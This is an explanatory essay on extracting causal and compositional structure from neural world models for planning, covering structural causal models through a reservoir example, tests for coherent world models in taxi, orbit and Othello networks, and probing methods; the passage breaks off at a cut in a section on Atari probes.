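# Extracting causal and compositional structure from learned world models for planning and counterfactual reasoning

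## What a learned world model is and what is to be extracted from it

A world model is a learned model that represents the state of an environment and how that state changes, with or without an agent's actions. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could use it to try out alternatives before acting, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) recounts. Engineers now train neural networks to do something similar for robots, cars and board games. The network takes in camera frames or a record of moves and predicts what comes next, often for several possible actions.

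The network stores what it has learned as unlabelled numbers. To extract that knowledge, and not just the forecasts, someone has to find which quantities the network represents, which of them affect which others, how the parts combine, and what the network would forecast for a case that never happened. People could then look for a way to bring about some outcome and check it before acting.

### The parts of a world model

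Researchers disagree on what counts as a world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) separates two senses of the term. In the first, a world model is a tool for understanding that compresses sensory data into stable internal states, which expose the things, relations and mechanisms in the present situation. In the second, it is a tool for prediction, judged by how well it simulates what happens next. The difference matters for extraction because a video generator can produce very convincing futures without reliably tracking hidden state or causes, in which case it may contain little worth extracting.

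Most of the systems still share a few parts, which *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly as follows.

The encoder turns observations into a latent state z, a vector of numbers that represents what the network has inferred about the present situation. It usually uses the whole history of observations and actions, because a single frame does not show how fast a ball is moving or what has just rolled behind a box.

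The transition model, or dynamics model, takes the latent state z and an action a and gives a probability distribution over the next latent state z′, written p(z′ | z, a). A rollout runs the model forward over several steps, using each predicted state as the input to the next step. The model receives no new observations during a rollout, so early errors carry over into later predictions.

A world model can also have heads, which are small output networks that read the latent state. A reward head estimates the reward from the current step, a value head estimates the total reward from here on, and an action head (or policy) estimates which action to take. Some models also have a decoder, which turns the latent state back into a picture. DeepMind's MuZero, which reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, has reward, value and action heads but no decoder. Its latent state therefore needed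 to contain only information relevant to winning, and the model produces no picture for researchers to inspect.

Designs differ in where they keep these parts. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 model compressed each 64×64-pixel frame into 32 numbers and used a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from step to step, to predict the next 32. They then trained a controller inside the model's rollouts and transferred it to the real task. The model's successors PlaNet and Dreamer split the latent state into a deterministic part, which carries memory, and a random part, which carries uncertainty, so a researcher looking for a variable may find it in either.

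Google DeepMind's Genie is a token model, which converts video into discrete tokens and predicts the next ones, much as a language model predicts text. Its training videos came from the internet without any record of actions, so it also had to learn a set of actions, and someone has to find out what each action does. Meta's V-JEPA 2 is a joint-embedding model, which predicts the encoder's representation of the missing or future part of a scene rather than its pixels.

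A world model is harder to locate in a language model, which has no component labelled "encoder" or "transition". If a language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello represents the board, it does so somewhere in its activations (the numbers passing through the network), and it updates the board while computing the next move. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls models of this kind, which capture predictive regularities without a separate dynamics function, "implicit", and calls those with a transition that one can run "explicit". Whether language models hold coherent world models is disputed. Quanta Magazine reports the view that they mostly learn "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that do not form a model of the board.

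Dreamer has an explicit transition, so anyone with access to it can run it forward under whatever actions they like and collect the forecasts. But its latent state is a list of unnamed numbers which, as *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) notes, need not have any causal or semantic interpretation. The forecasts therefore come with no account of what produced them, and giving that account requires a different kind of object.

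### Structural causal models, with a reservoir

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by an equation from its direct causes and a noise term, together with a probability distribution over the noise. The noise represents whatever the model leaves out. The right-hand side of each equation produces the left-hand side, so the terms can't be rearranged freely as they can in ordinary algebra.

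Take a reservoir with three variables. The inflow U is a whole number of metres from 0 to 4, each equally likely, and nothing else in the model causes it. Operators choose the gate opening G by looking at the inflow: they set G = 3 when U = 4, and otherwise G = 1. The level then follows from both:

L = 6 + U − G

So inflow affects the gate (through the operators) and the level, and the gate affects the level. Draining the reservoir does not stop the rain, even though the equation can be rearranged as U = L − 6 + G and still holds on every day of the year.

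Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, sorts causal questions into three levels, which Oh describes as seeing, doing and imagining. In the reservoir example, the questions at each level have different answers.

An observational question is about which values occur together, for example, how high the water is on days when the gate stands at 3. The operators open the gate that far only when the inflow is 4, so the open gate is evidence of a wet day, and the level is 6 + 4 − 3 = 7.

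An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, regardless of its usual causes. In the model, this means replacing the variable's equation with a constant and leaving all the other equations unchanged. Setting the gate to 3 is written do(G = 3). The gate's position then gives no information about the inflow, so the expected inflow stays at its ordinary average of 2, and the expected level is 6 + 2 − 3 = 5.

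The gap between 7 and 5 is a serious error, but comparing recorded levels across gate settings gives a worse one. Setting G = 1 gives an average level of 7 and setting G = 3 gives 5, so opening the gate lowers the water by two metres. In the records, however, the level averages 7 on days with the gate wide open and 6.5 on days with it nearly shut (G = 1), when the inflow ranges from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. Read causally, those averages would mean that opening the gate raises the reservoir by half a metre. The inflow is a confounder, a common cause of the gate and the level, and here it is strong enough to reverse the sign of the apparent effect.

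A counterfactual asks what would have happened in this same case if one thing had been different. Suppose that on a particular day the gate stood at 1 and the level was 8. What would the level have been had the gate been at 3? The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the noise from what actually happened. Here U = 8 − 6 + 1 = 3.
2. Intervene on the model: replace the operators' rule with G = 3.
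3. Compute the result with the inflow of that day: 6 + 3 − 3 = 6.

The answer is 6 and not 5, because that day was wetter than average and would still have been so with the gate open. (In this example one could also have taken the average effect of two metres off the observed 8. That works only because the gate takes off the same amount whatever the inflow. If the effect of the gate depended on the inflow, the shortcut would fail and one would need the equations themselves.)

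### The network's computation and the world it represents

A network is a causal system, in which numbers in one layer help to produce numbers in the next. If it holds a world model, it also represents a second causal system, made of rain, gates and water. Someone analyzing the network can easily report the causal structure of one system as that of the other.

Causal arrows in a network's computation can point the opposite way from those in the environment it models. Suppose a network reads a reservoir's gate setting G and level L, and has to forecast the level for other gate settings on the same day. The inflow isn't measured, but the network can recover it as L − 6 + G, and training would reward it for doing so. If a researcher then overwrites the network's internal value for the level, its internal value for the inflow changes. The arrow therefore runs from level to inflow in the computation,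 although inflow determines level in the reservoir. A diagram with that arrow would correctly describe the network but would be wrong about the reservoir.

Claims about the computation are unusually easy to test because a researcher can edit the network. The standard tool is activation patching, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes as a causal intervention on a component. The researcher replaces the component's output with its value from a different input and measures how the model's output changes. This is an intervention in the sense defined above. The researcher can change any internal number and rerun the same input repeatedly with everything else held fixed. For example, the claim that component A affects component C only through component B predicts the results of particular edits, which the researcher can then make.

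Editing also helps researchers study the represented world, up to a point. They can change the number that stands for the gate, run the transition and see which way the forecast level moves. This shows what the network has learned about gates, but no edit can show whether what it learned is true.

Suppose the operators' logbook has two columns, gate and level, and engineers train a second network on it. The best possible forecasts from that data are 7 metres for an open gate and 6.5 for a nearly closed one, so a well-trained network will produce them. Changing the gate input from 1 to 3 always raises the forecast by half a metre. The extracted description, "opening the gate raises the water", is perfectly faithful to the network because it matches what the network computes, including under intervention on its input. But it would mislead someone trying to lower the reservoir. They would close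 the gate, bringing the expected level to 7 metres, when opening it would have brought the level to 5.

Kori and Russo state when a forecast given an action counts as the effect of setting that action. The actions in the data must have been random, or at least nothing unmeasured can have influenced both the action and the outcome once the state is known. Each action must also have had some chance of occurring in each state. Otherwise, the forecast is "only a predictive conditional". The logbook meets neither condition. It omits the inflow, and adding it as a third column would not be enough, because the gate never stood at 3 with an inflow below 4, so a forecast for such a day is extrapolation. Models trained on internet video are probably in a similar position, as the people in the footage acted for reasons that the camera often did not record.

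So a claim about the represented world needs evidence from outside the network. For the reservoir, the best check is to open the gate on randomly chosen days. If that isn't allowed, the next best is to find days when the gate moved for a reason unrelated to rain, such as maintenance, and compare the levels.

### Where the aim comes from

Extracting what a network has learned is more work than having it give advice or letting it act, and the reason to do it comes from AI safety. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes the thinking of Chris Olah, who then led the interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah was unhappy that people who worried about dangerous AI agents seemed to have accepted that somebody must build agents. His alternative, called microscope AI, was to train a predictive model on a body of data, inspect its internals to find out what it had learned, and use those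 insights to inform whatever actions people want to take. His example was Google Translate. The ordinary product gives you translations, whereas a microscope would give you access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in it.

In the discussion under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah credited the name to Nick Cammarata and much of the idea to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, came close to specifying the whole task. He hoped the work would extract both features and the causal and compositional relationships needed for counterfactual reasoning and planning, and even provide a way to search the causal pathways for a desired consequence.

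Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned microscope AI into a two-step procedure. Developers train a predictive model while using transparency tools to verify that it performs no optimisation, then use the same tools to find out what it has learned and to guide human decisions. He also noted that it is unclear whether a powerful world model can exist without an optimiser inside, because a model that can answer "what is the best action for agent A in state x" very likely has to run some kind of optimisation. This worry remains when the extracted model is used for planning, since planning requires search, but it matters whether the search runs inside the network or outside it in a program that people can read.

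Olah himself doubted that microscopes could compete with agents. Hubinger thought microscopes were hopeless for fine motor control and for decisions too small and numerous to pay a human to make, but much more promising for a few large decisions, where keeping a person involved costs little.

In a later review in the same discussion, Daniel Filan noted that go players had had open-source programs stronger than AlphaGo for some time. They had learned a lot from the programs' moves and win probabilities, but he knew of no new go knowledge that came from looking inside the programs. The record has since improved. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists several successes, including chess concepts taught to grandmasters and previously unknown features of cell shape that predict protein expression in immune cells. However, these are mostly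 individual concepts or predictors. The one causal graph on the list came from psychology articles that researchers processed with a language model, which is quite different from extracting a causal model from a network's internals.

### The steps in order

For reverse engineering in general, Sharkey and colleagues give three steps: break the network into parts, describe what the parts do, and test the descriptions, going back if they fail. Getting out a model that people can plan on takes more than that. On the reservoir, the work would go like this:

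1. Check that the network holds a model of the reservoir at all, and not a stock of rules of thumb that happen to give good forecasts.
2. Find the variables: what in the latent state stands for inflow, gate and level, and what stands for things that people have no word for.
3. Establish which variables act on which, and keep the order in which the network computes them apart from the causal order it represents.
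4. Find the compositional structure, meaning an organisation into reusable parts whose joint behaviour follows from the parts and how they are combined. With several reservoirs on one river, the question would be whether the network applies one rule to every gate or has learned each gate separately.
5. Put counterfactual questions to the model, and see whether it carries the inflow of the particular day into the altered case (and gets 6) or falls back on the average (and gets 5).
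6. Write the result down as a program, an automaton or a graph, which a person can read and a computer can run.
7. If the network is an agent that chooses actions, read from its internal states any plan it has already formed.
8. Search the extracted model for ways to reach the outcome that people want.
9. Have people check both the model and the proposed plan, against the reservoir as well as against the network, before anyone touches the gate.

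## Checking that there is a world model to extract

A network that forecasts the reservoir well might keep track of the inflow, the gate and the level, and update all three each day. Or it might hold a few hundred rules such as "after two wet days with the gate at 1, add half a metre", each accurate on the days it covers, with nothing to keep them consistent. The two kinds of network would be hard to tell apart on ordinary days. But the second kind has no single causal graph inside it, and anyone who drew one would be imposing that structure themselves. It is therefore worth checking which kind of network one has before studying its internals for months.

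There are two ways to check whether a network has a world model. One is to look for outputs that no coherent model would produce. The other is to look for the state of the environment in the network's activations and check whether the network uses it. The two methods can give different results for the same network.

### Taxi routes

The easiest behavioural test is to count how often the network's next prediction is legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that a model can score well on this test without tracking the state. They imagine a variant of Connect-4 on a grid a thousand rows high, in which players drop disks until the grid is full. Every column is a legal move until it fills up, so a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

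A better test has to look further ahead. Suppose the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two histories lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations are possible after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is possible after one and not after the other, although it may take many steps to show. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this:

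- Compression: take two histories that end in the same state, and check that the network allows the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: take two histories that end in different states, and compare the continuations that really tell them apart with those that tell them apart according to the network. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of the real ones that it finds.

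The network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 0.01.

They tried this on Manhattan, as a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on taxi rides written as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One set of rides followed shortest paths, another followed shortest paths on maps with altered distances, and a third wandered at random. The results looked excellent at first. Between 96% and 99% of the generated routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. A probe could also read the current intersection from the last layer. The new scores were much worse:

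| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Two histories that end in the same state should allow exactly the same continuations, so the compression score gives a pair zero if the network wrongly distinguishes them even once. A score of 0.10 therefore means that about nine pairs in ten showed at least one disagreement, not that nine-tenths of the continuations were wrong. The low recall of the first two networks may not indicate a faulty world model, since training only on efficient routes would lead a network to give legal but roundabout turns a low probability. This explanation doesn't apply to the network trained on random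 walks, which still failed on half the pairs.

They also drew the street map that each network's routes implied, using real streets wherever the routes allowed. The maps contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so random mistakes alone did not explain the distortions in the network's map.

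The most worrying result for planning came from detours. The researchers gave each turn a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal turn the network had ranked lowest. For the network trained on shortest paths, this cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and a 10% chance cut it to 6%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes about half the time when 75% of its turns were replaced. Searching a model for a new way to reach an outcome is a lot like taking a detour, because it involves actions that nobody in the data took.

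These scores apply to particular networks, not to transformers in general. On the same benchmark, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports substantial gains from making the network deeper (48 layers, against 12 in the smaller of the original designs). It also changes the test pairs so that none requires longer planning than the training routes did, because poor planning can be mistaken for a poor map. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026).

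### Orbits, and which model to test for

Besides checking a network's outputs on its own task, one can test how it generalises from a small amount of new data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) do this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with a method they call an inductive bias probe, which, unlike an ordinary probe, doesn't read internal states. The tester chooses a candidate state, such as the positions, velocities and masses of the planets, and builds many small datasets in which the answer depends only on that state. The tester then fine-tunes the network on each dataset (trains it a little further) and looks at its answers for new inputs. If the network works with the candidate state, it should give the same answer to inputs with the same state, and usually different answers to inputs with different states.

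Their main example was a transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect). They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet, and it did badly. To see what rule it was following, they ran a symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the outputs, on five samples of solar systems and got five different laws. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true state, the search found Newton's law every time.

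The network predicts well but seems to have learned no coherent world model. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this failure to how the network received its data. The original design cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own randomly initialised vector, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from those vectors with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud of points. Without an accurate representation of distance, the network was unlikely to learn a force that depends on it.

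Liu and colleagues fed in continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the inputs during training so that errors would not build up over a rollout. They also varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force.

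A network that sees two positions of a planet can hardly predict the third without working out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force if the planet's mass is fixed, whereas a network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse and follow it. Both are coherent ways to represent an orbit, but a network that uses the ellipse would fail a test for Newton's variables. So a failed test shows that the network lacks the model the tester had in mind, but it may still have a different one.

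The ellipse is still less useful to extract, because it doesn't represent how a passing star or a lighter sun would change the orbit. But the network that fitted ellipses made better long-range forecasts, because its method is less sensitive to noise. Someone who picked the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have picked the one less able to answer counterfactual questions.

The reply does not answer all of the original criticism. Liu and colleagues used probes and did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so it is unclear whether the force network would pass it. They also simplified the data to a single time interval, where the original had two. Their probes found force because the researchers already knew to look for it.

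### Othello from the inside

The best-known evidence from inside a network comes from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers on lists of moves, without showing them the board or the rules. They then trained probes that could read the state of each square from the activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to suit it. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe was enough if it labelled disks as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

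The edits are better evidence here than the probes. A probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use to produce its output, and, as Vafa and colleagues point out, several different descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations. If editing the supposed board changes the moves accordingly, the network is at least using something closely tied to that board.

The 2024 paper by Vafa and colleagues applied two behavioural tests, compression and distinction, to two of Li's networks that had given similar results on probes and on a count of legal moves. The network trained on synthetic games passed, but the one trained on championship games did poorly on both tests and broke down immediately when the researchers forced unusual moves on it. As with the taxis, the network with the more varied training data had learned more of the structure.

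In the 2025 tests, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for giving the same answer to games that had reached the same board, and 0.62 for giving different answers to different boards. A network with random initial weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. So training on Othello had given the transformer no measurable tendency to rely on the board state in a new task. In a further experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. It often output a wrong board that allowed exactly the right set of next moves, which suggests that some of these networks keep only as much of the board as they need to identify legal moves. That is enough to do well in training, but planning ten moves ahead also requires the other squares.

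*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* (2025) objects to drawing negative conclusions from results like these. It argues that anyone who claims a model lacks a robust world model should either examine its internals or give a reason to think the behavioural test brought out everything the model had learned. I think the taxi table supports this objection. The probe recovered the taxi's correct intersection from the last layer 91% of the time, yet the network's output was inconsistent and it scored 0.10 on compression.

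In such a case it is reasonable to extract the current state, but how the network moves from one state to the next needs separate evidence.

### When competence implies a model

For some agents, success at enough tasks is itself proof of a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this under the following assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees them fully, and every state is reachable from every other.
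- The transition probabilities stay the same over time, and there are at least two actions.
- The agent takes a goal and the history so far and always picks the same action for the same input.
- Goals are sequences of sub-goals ("reach the pump, press the button, see it start"), or a choice between such sequences. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

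The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can press a button that starts a pump with probability 0.3, and a researcher wants to recover that number from the robot's choices alone.

1. Give the robot an either-or goal. It can take action a and then have the pump start at most k times in ten presses, or take action b and then have it start more than k times. After each press it returns to the button and tries again.
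2. Watch its first action. The robot has no influence over whether the pump starts, so all it can do is choose the likelier bet, and its first action gives the choice away.
3. Repeat with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, and note the value at which the robot switches from b to a.
4. Divide that value by ten.

The chance of at most two starts is 0.38, and the chance of at most three is 0.65. A perfect robot therefore switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must also switch there, because switching at any other point would exceed that rate. Switching one step early would require a failure rate of about 0.38 or more.

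A goal of ten presses has depth 21, with two sub-goals for each press plus the opening action. With a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.42 / 18), or about 0.15. With a hundred presses, the depth is 201 and the bound falls to √(0.42 / 180), or about 0.05. Increasing the depth about tenfold therefore cuts the bound by a factor of about three. Greater depth can also make up for a higher failure rate. At depth 201, the bound is about 0.15 even when δ = 0.9.

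The bound is less informative for rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, the error bound at depth 201 with δ = 0.1 is also about 0.01, so the agent may have learned nothing about whether the event can happen. This is a problem for checking plans against unlikely disasters.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee put no useful limit on the error, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. They also proved that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only goals achievable in the next step. Such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities, so skill at one-step tasks is not evidence that an agent has a world model.

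*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem that makes a stronger assumption about the agent and reaches a stronger conclusion. If an agent keeps performing well under a large enough set of interventions on the process that generates its data, it must have learned an approximate causal model. The model is exact if the agent is optimal.

In the reservoir example, an agent given new targets for inflow and level needs only the joint probabilities of tomorrow's inflow and level, given today's state and the gate setting. Those probabilities fit a causal arrow in either direction between the same day's inflow and level. But if engineers divert a tributary, the agent has to know that the change in inflow will change the level. Adapting to new goals therefore requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new conditions, and an agent tested only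 on new goals may not have the causal arrows a planner needs.

There is also a route through action values, for agents that estimate how good each action is. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

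Here r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the highest action value in the next state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Usually one computes Q from P, but if Q, r and γ are known, the equation is linear in the unknown P. Suppose γ = 0.9 and pressing the button brings no immediate reward and leads to one of two states, worth 10 and 0. If the action value is 2.7, then 2.7 = 0.9 × 10 × P, so the probability of reaching the state worth 10 is P = 0.3.

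With twenty possible next states, a single task gives one equation for nineteen unknown probabilities, so recovering them requires action values from at least nineteen tasks with sufficiently different rewards. Errors in the action values cause errors in the probabilities, which grow when the tasks are too similar. Alistair Letcher and colleagues study how to recover world models from action values in *Inverting the Bellman equation* (2026).

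None of these results produces a readable model. The betting procedure returns a table of transition probabilities between states the researcher has already named. It doesn't identify variables, and for just 20 states and 5 actions the table has 2,000 entries. It also doesn't show where in the network the information is stored or whether the agent uses it to plan. The 2025 theorem doesn't cover agents that see only part of their environment, which include most agents outside games and simulations. And it recovers the environment's true probabilities to within an error, whereas someone extracting a model may also want to know the agent's mistakes. Richens and colleagues note that the same procedure returns the agent's own model if one assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model.

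### Running the transition forward

When a network has an explicit transition, a more direct check is to run it and compare its predictions with what happens in the environment. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. Different environment states must get different latent states, and predicting the next latent state must give the same result as letting the environment take its step and encoding the outcome. Faithful here means faithful to the environment, not to the network. They measure the second condition with latent rollout consistency, the R² between the latent state at the end of a rollout and the one the encoder infers from what really happened.

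One study tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 (which, like DreamerV3, learns from rewards, but has no decoder) and LeWM (which learns only to predict its own latent states) on three simple control tasks, including CartPole, in which the agent has to swing up and balance a pole attached to a cart. When the models received the true state, their rollouts were good. On CartPole, TD-MPC2 scored 97% after ten steps and LeWM scored 99.9% after thirty. With camera images as input, TD-MPC2's score after ten steps fell to 30%. Across the tasks, the models trained on reward could still earn high rewards with rollouts this poor.

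High consistency did not guarantee success either. When working from images, LeWM had 97% consistency after ten steps but earned a reward of 151, compared with 757 when it had the true state. This is probably because swinging up the pole takes much longer than ten steps.

Much of the trouble was with velocities. Probes read positions well from the latent states but velocities less accurately, and giving the models the true velocities raised TD-MPC2's score from 30% to 81%. In a separate simulation, the researchers kept a perfect encoding of the state and added noise only to the transition. Probes still recovered the state perfectly while the rollouts and the reward got worse, so a probe's success is not evidence that the transition is accurate.

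Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may hold predictive information that compensates for an inaccurate transition model, and cite the work on inverting the Bellman equation. If so, the transition model would be the wrong place to look for the world model. They present their results as counterexamples from small deterministic tasks, and do not claim that all such models fail. Their definition is also strict, since a model like MuZero's may, by design, discard details that don't affect winning. But a planner would run these same rollouts, so a model that stops tracking a pole accurately within half a second is poorly suited to planning.

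### Signs that extraction should not go ahead

Some results are good reasons to stop, or at least to change the network before going further:

- Histories that end in the same state often lead to different continuations, even on tests short enough to rule out bad planning as the cause.
- Forcing an unusual but legal action on the network once in a hundred steps ruins a large share of its runs.
- Over the number of steps that a plan would need, rollouts do no better than assuming that nothing changes.
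- After fine-tuning on simple functions of the state, the network does no better than one that started from random weights, or follows a different formula on each sample.
- Probes can read the state, but overwriting it leaves the output unchanged.

A single bad result should usually lead to another test with different candidate variables or a different method. If the failures persist, more varied training data may help more than better extraction tools, judging by the taxi and Othello networks. If the network passes the state test but fails the transition test, people can still use it to identify the current state, but they should not use it to choose actions.

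## Finding the variables in the internal states

Suppose a network has passed these checks and its latent state is 512 numbers. The inflow might be one of those numbers, a weighted sum of all 512, or a more complicated function of them. Finding it requires writing down that function and then showing that the network uses the result.

### Recording and replaying internal states

Finding the variables requires reading and changing the internal states at every step of a run. Tools for language models do this through hooks, small functions that read or replace the numbers passing through a chosen point in the network. But those tools don't represent actions, environment steps or rollouts, so researchers have had to rewrite their code for each new world model. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldModelLens, an open-source tool that lets researchers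 write each analysis only once.

To connect a model, someone writes an adapter with four required methods:

- `encode` takes an observation oₜ and the previous memory state, and gives a distribution over codes for the present situation.
- `sample_z` draws one code zₜ from that distribution.
- `transition` takes the memory state sₜ, the code zₜ and an action aₜ (if the model uses actions) and gives the next memory state.
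- `initial_state` supplies the memory state at the start.

The analyses use the pair (sₜ, zₜ) as the latent state. A model can also have up to five heads: a decoder, a reward head, a head that estimates whether the episode will continue, an actor and a critic. A descriptor with seven yes-or-no fields records which heads exist, whether the model takes actions and whether it learned from rewards. Each analysis reads the descriptor and skips whatever the model lacks. DreamerV3 has all five heads, while PlaNet has only a decoder and a reward head.

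The tool stores each activation under the name of its component and the time step. A researcher can replace an activation h with any function of it, at one step or over a range of steps. Setting h to zero removes a component, and setting it to the value from another run is activation patching. For an imagined rollout, the tool draws each code from the model's own prediction. For an intervention replay, it reruns a recorded episode with an edit to measure how the edit changes the predicted future.

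One step of Challagundla and colleagues' test model took 202.5 milliseconds without the tool, 227.4 with hooks in place but inactive (about 12% more), and 1,360.4 with every activation recorded. At those rates, a thousand steps would take about 3.4, 3.8 and 23 minutes. These timings are provisional because the researchers have not yet published the hardware details or the variation between runs.

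The full demonstration covers one model family, I-JEPA, which predicts the missing parts of still images. I-JEPA doesn't take actions as input, so the demonstration provides little evidence about the functions a planner would need most, such as replaying an episode under a different action. Adapters exist for Dreamer, PlaNet, IRIS and others, but some rebuild the architecture without loading the published weights, so users who don't check for this may end up studying a different network from the one they intended.

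The demonstration did produce a useful warning that a network's attention map is a poor guide to where it keeps a variable. It compared two rankings of image patches in I-JEPA, one by how heavily the attention heads weighted them and the other by how much they affected the model's prediction according to a gradient-based measure. In three of the four layers, the correlation between the two rankings was indistinguishable from zero.

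### Probes for variables that people can name

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between looking for the components that fill a given role and looking for the roles of given components. Probes belong to the first approach. They need recorded latent states h₁ to h_N and the true value yᵢ of the candidate variable for each, usually from a simulator or from sensors whose readings the network never received. A linear probe finds the weights w and offset b that minimise

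(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

The first term is the average squared error. The second keeps the weights small, so the probe is less likely to fit noise. A nonlinear probe replaces w·h + b with a small neural network, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The researcher then scores the probe on episodes it was not trained on. Holding out single frames is not enough, because frames a moment apart are nearly identical.

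A probe can score highly by computing the variable itself. In the network that receives the gate setting G and the level L, for example, a layer that merely copies those inputs would let a linear probe recover the inflow perfectly, as L − 6 + G, even if the network never computed it. The baselines should therefore include a probe on the raw input and a probe on an untrained network of the same design.

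A flexible probe can also memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by giving the probe a second task that it can learn only by memorising. Their original task was to read the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurred. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

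| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained only 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task but was far better at memorising, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

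Control tasks need some adaptation for world models because many quantities drift with time in a rollout. If the reservoir falls throughout the dry season, a probe could learn to guess the level from the step number. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models that reason step by step. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can do well on the shuffled labels only by recognising the position. Shuffling labels in the same way, separately at each step of a rollout, would show how much of a probe's score comes from the step number.

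For a continuous variable, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the share of the control error that the probe removes:

1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

If a probe misses the level by 0.2 metres on average and misses shuffled levels by 0.8, it scores 0.75.

Control tasks assume that the representation gives no help with random labels, so any success is due to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. Using selectivity alongside the other baselines is safer than ranking probes by it alone.

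### Breakout and Pong

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models that had learned Atari games from the screen. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which produces frames by gradually removing noise. Zhang recorded 10,000 frames per game and took the true positions from the game's memory. These are the R² values for Breakout, from the best layer of each model:

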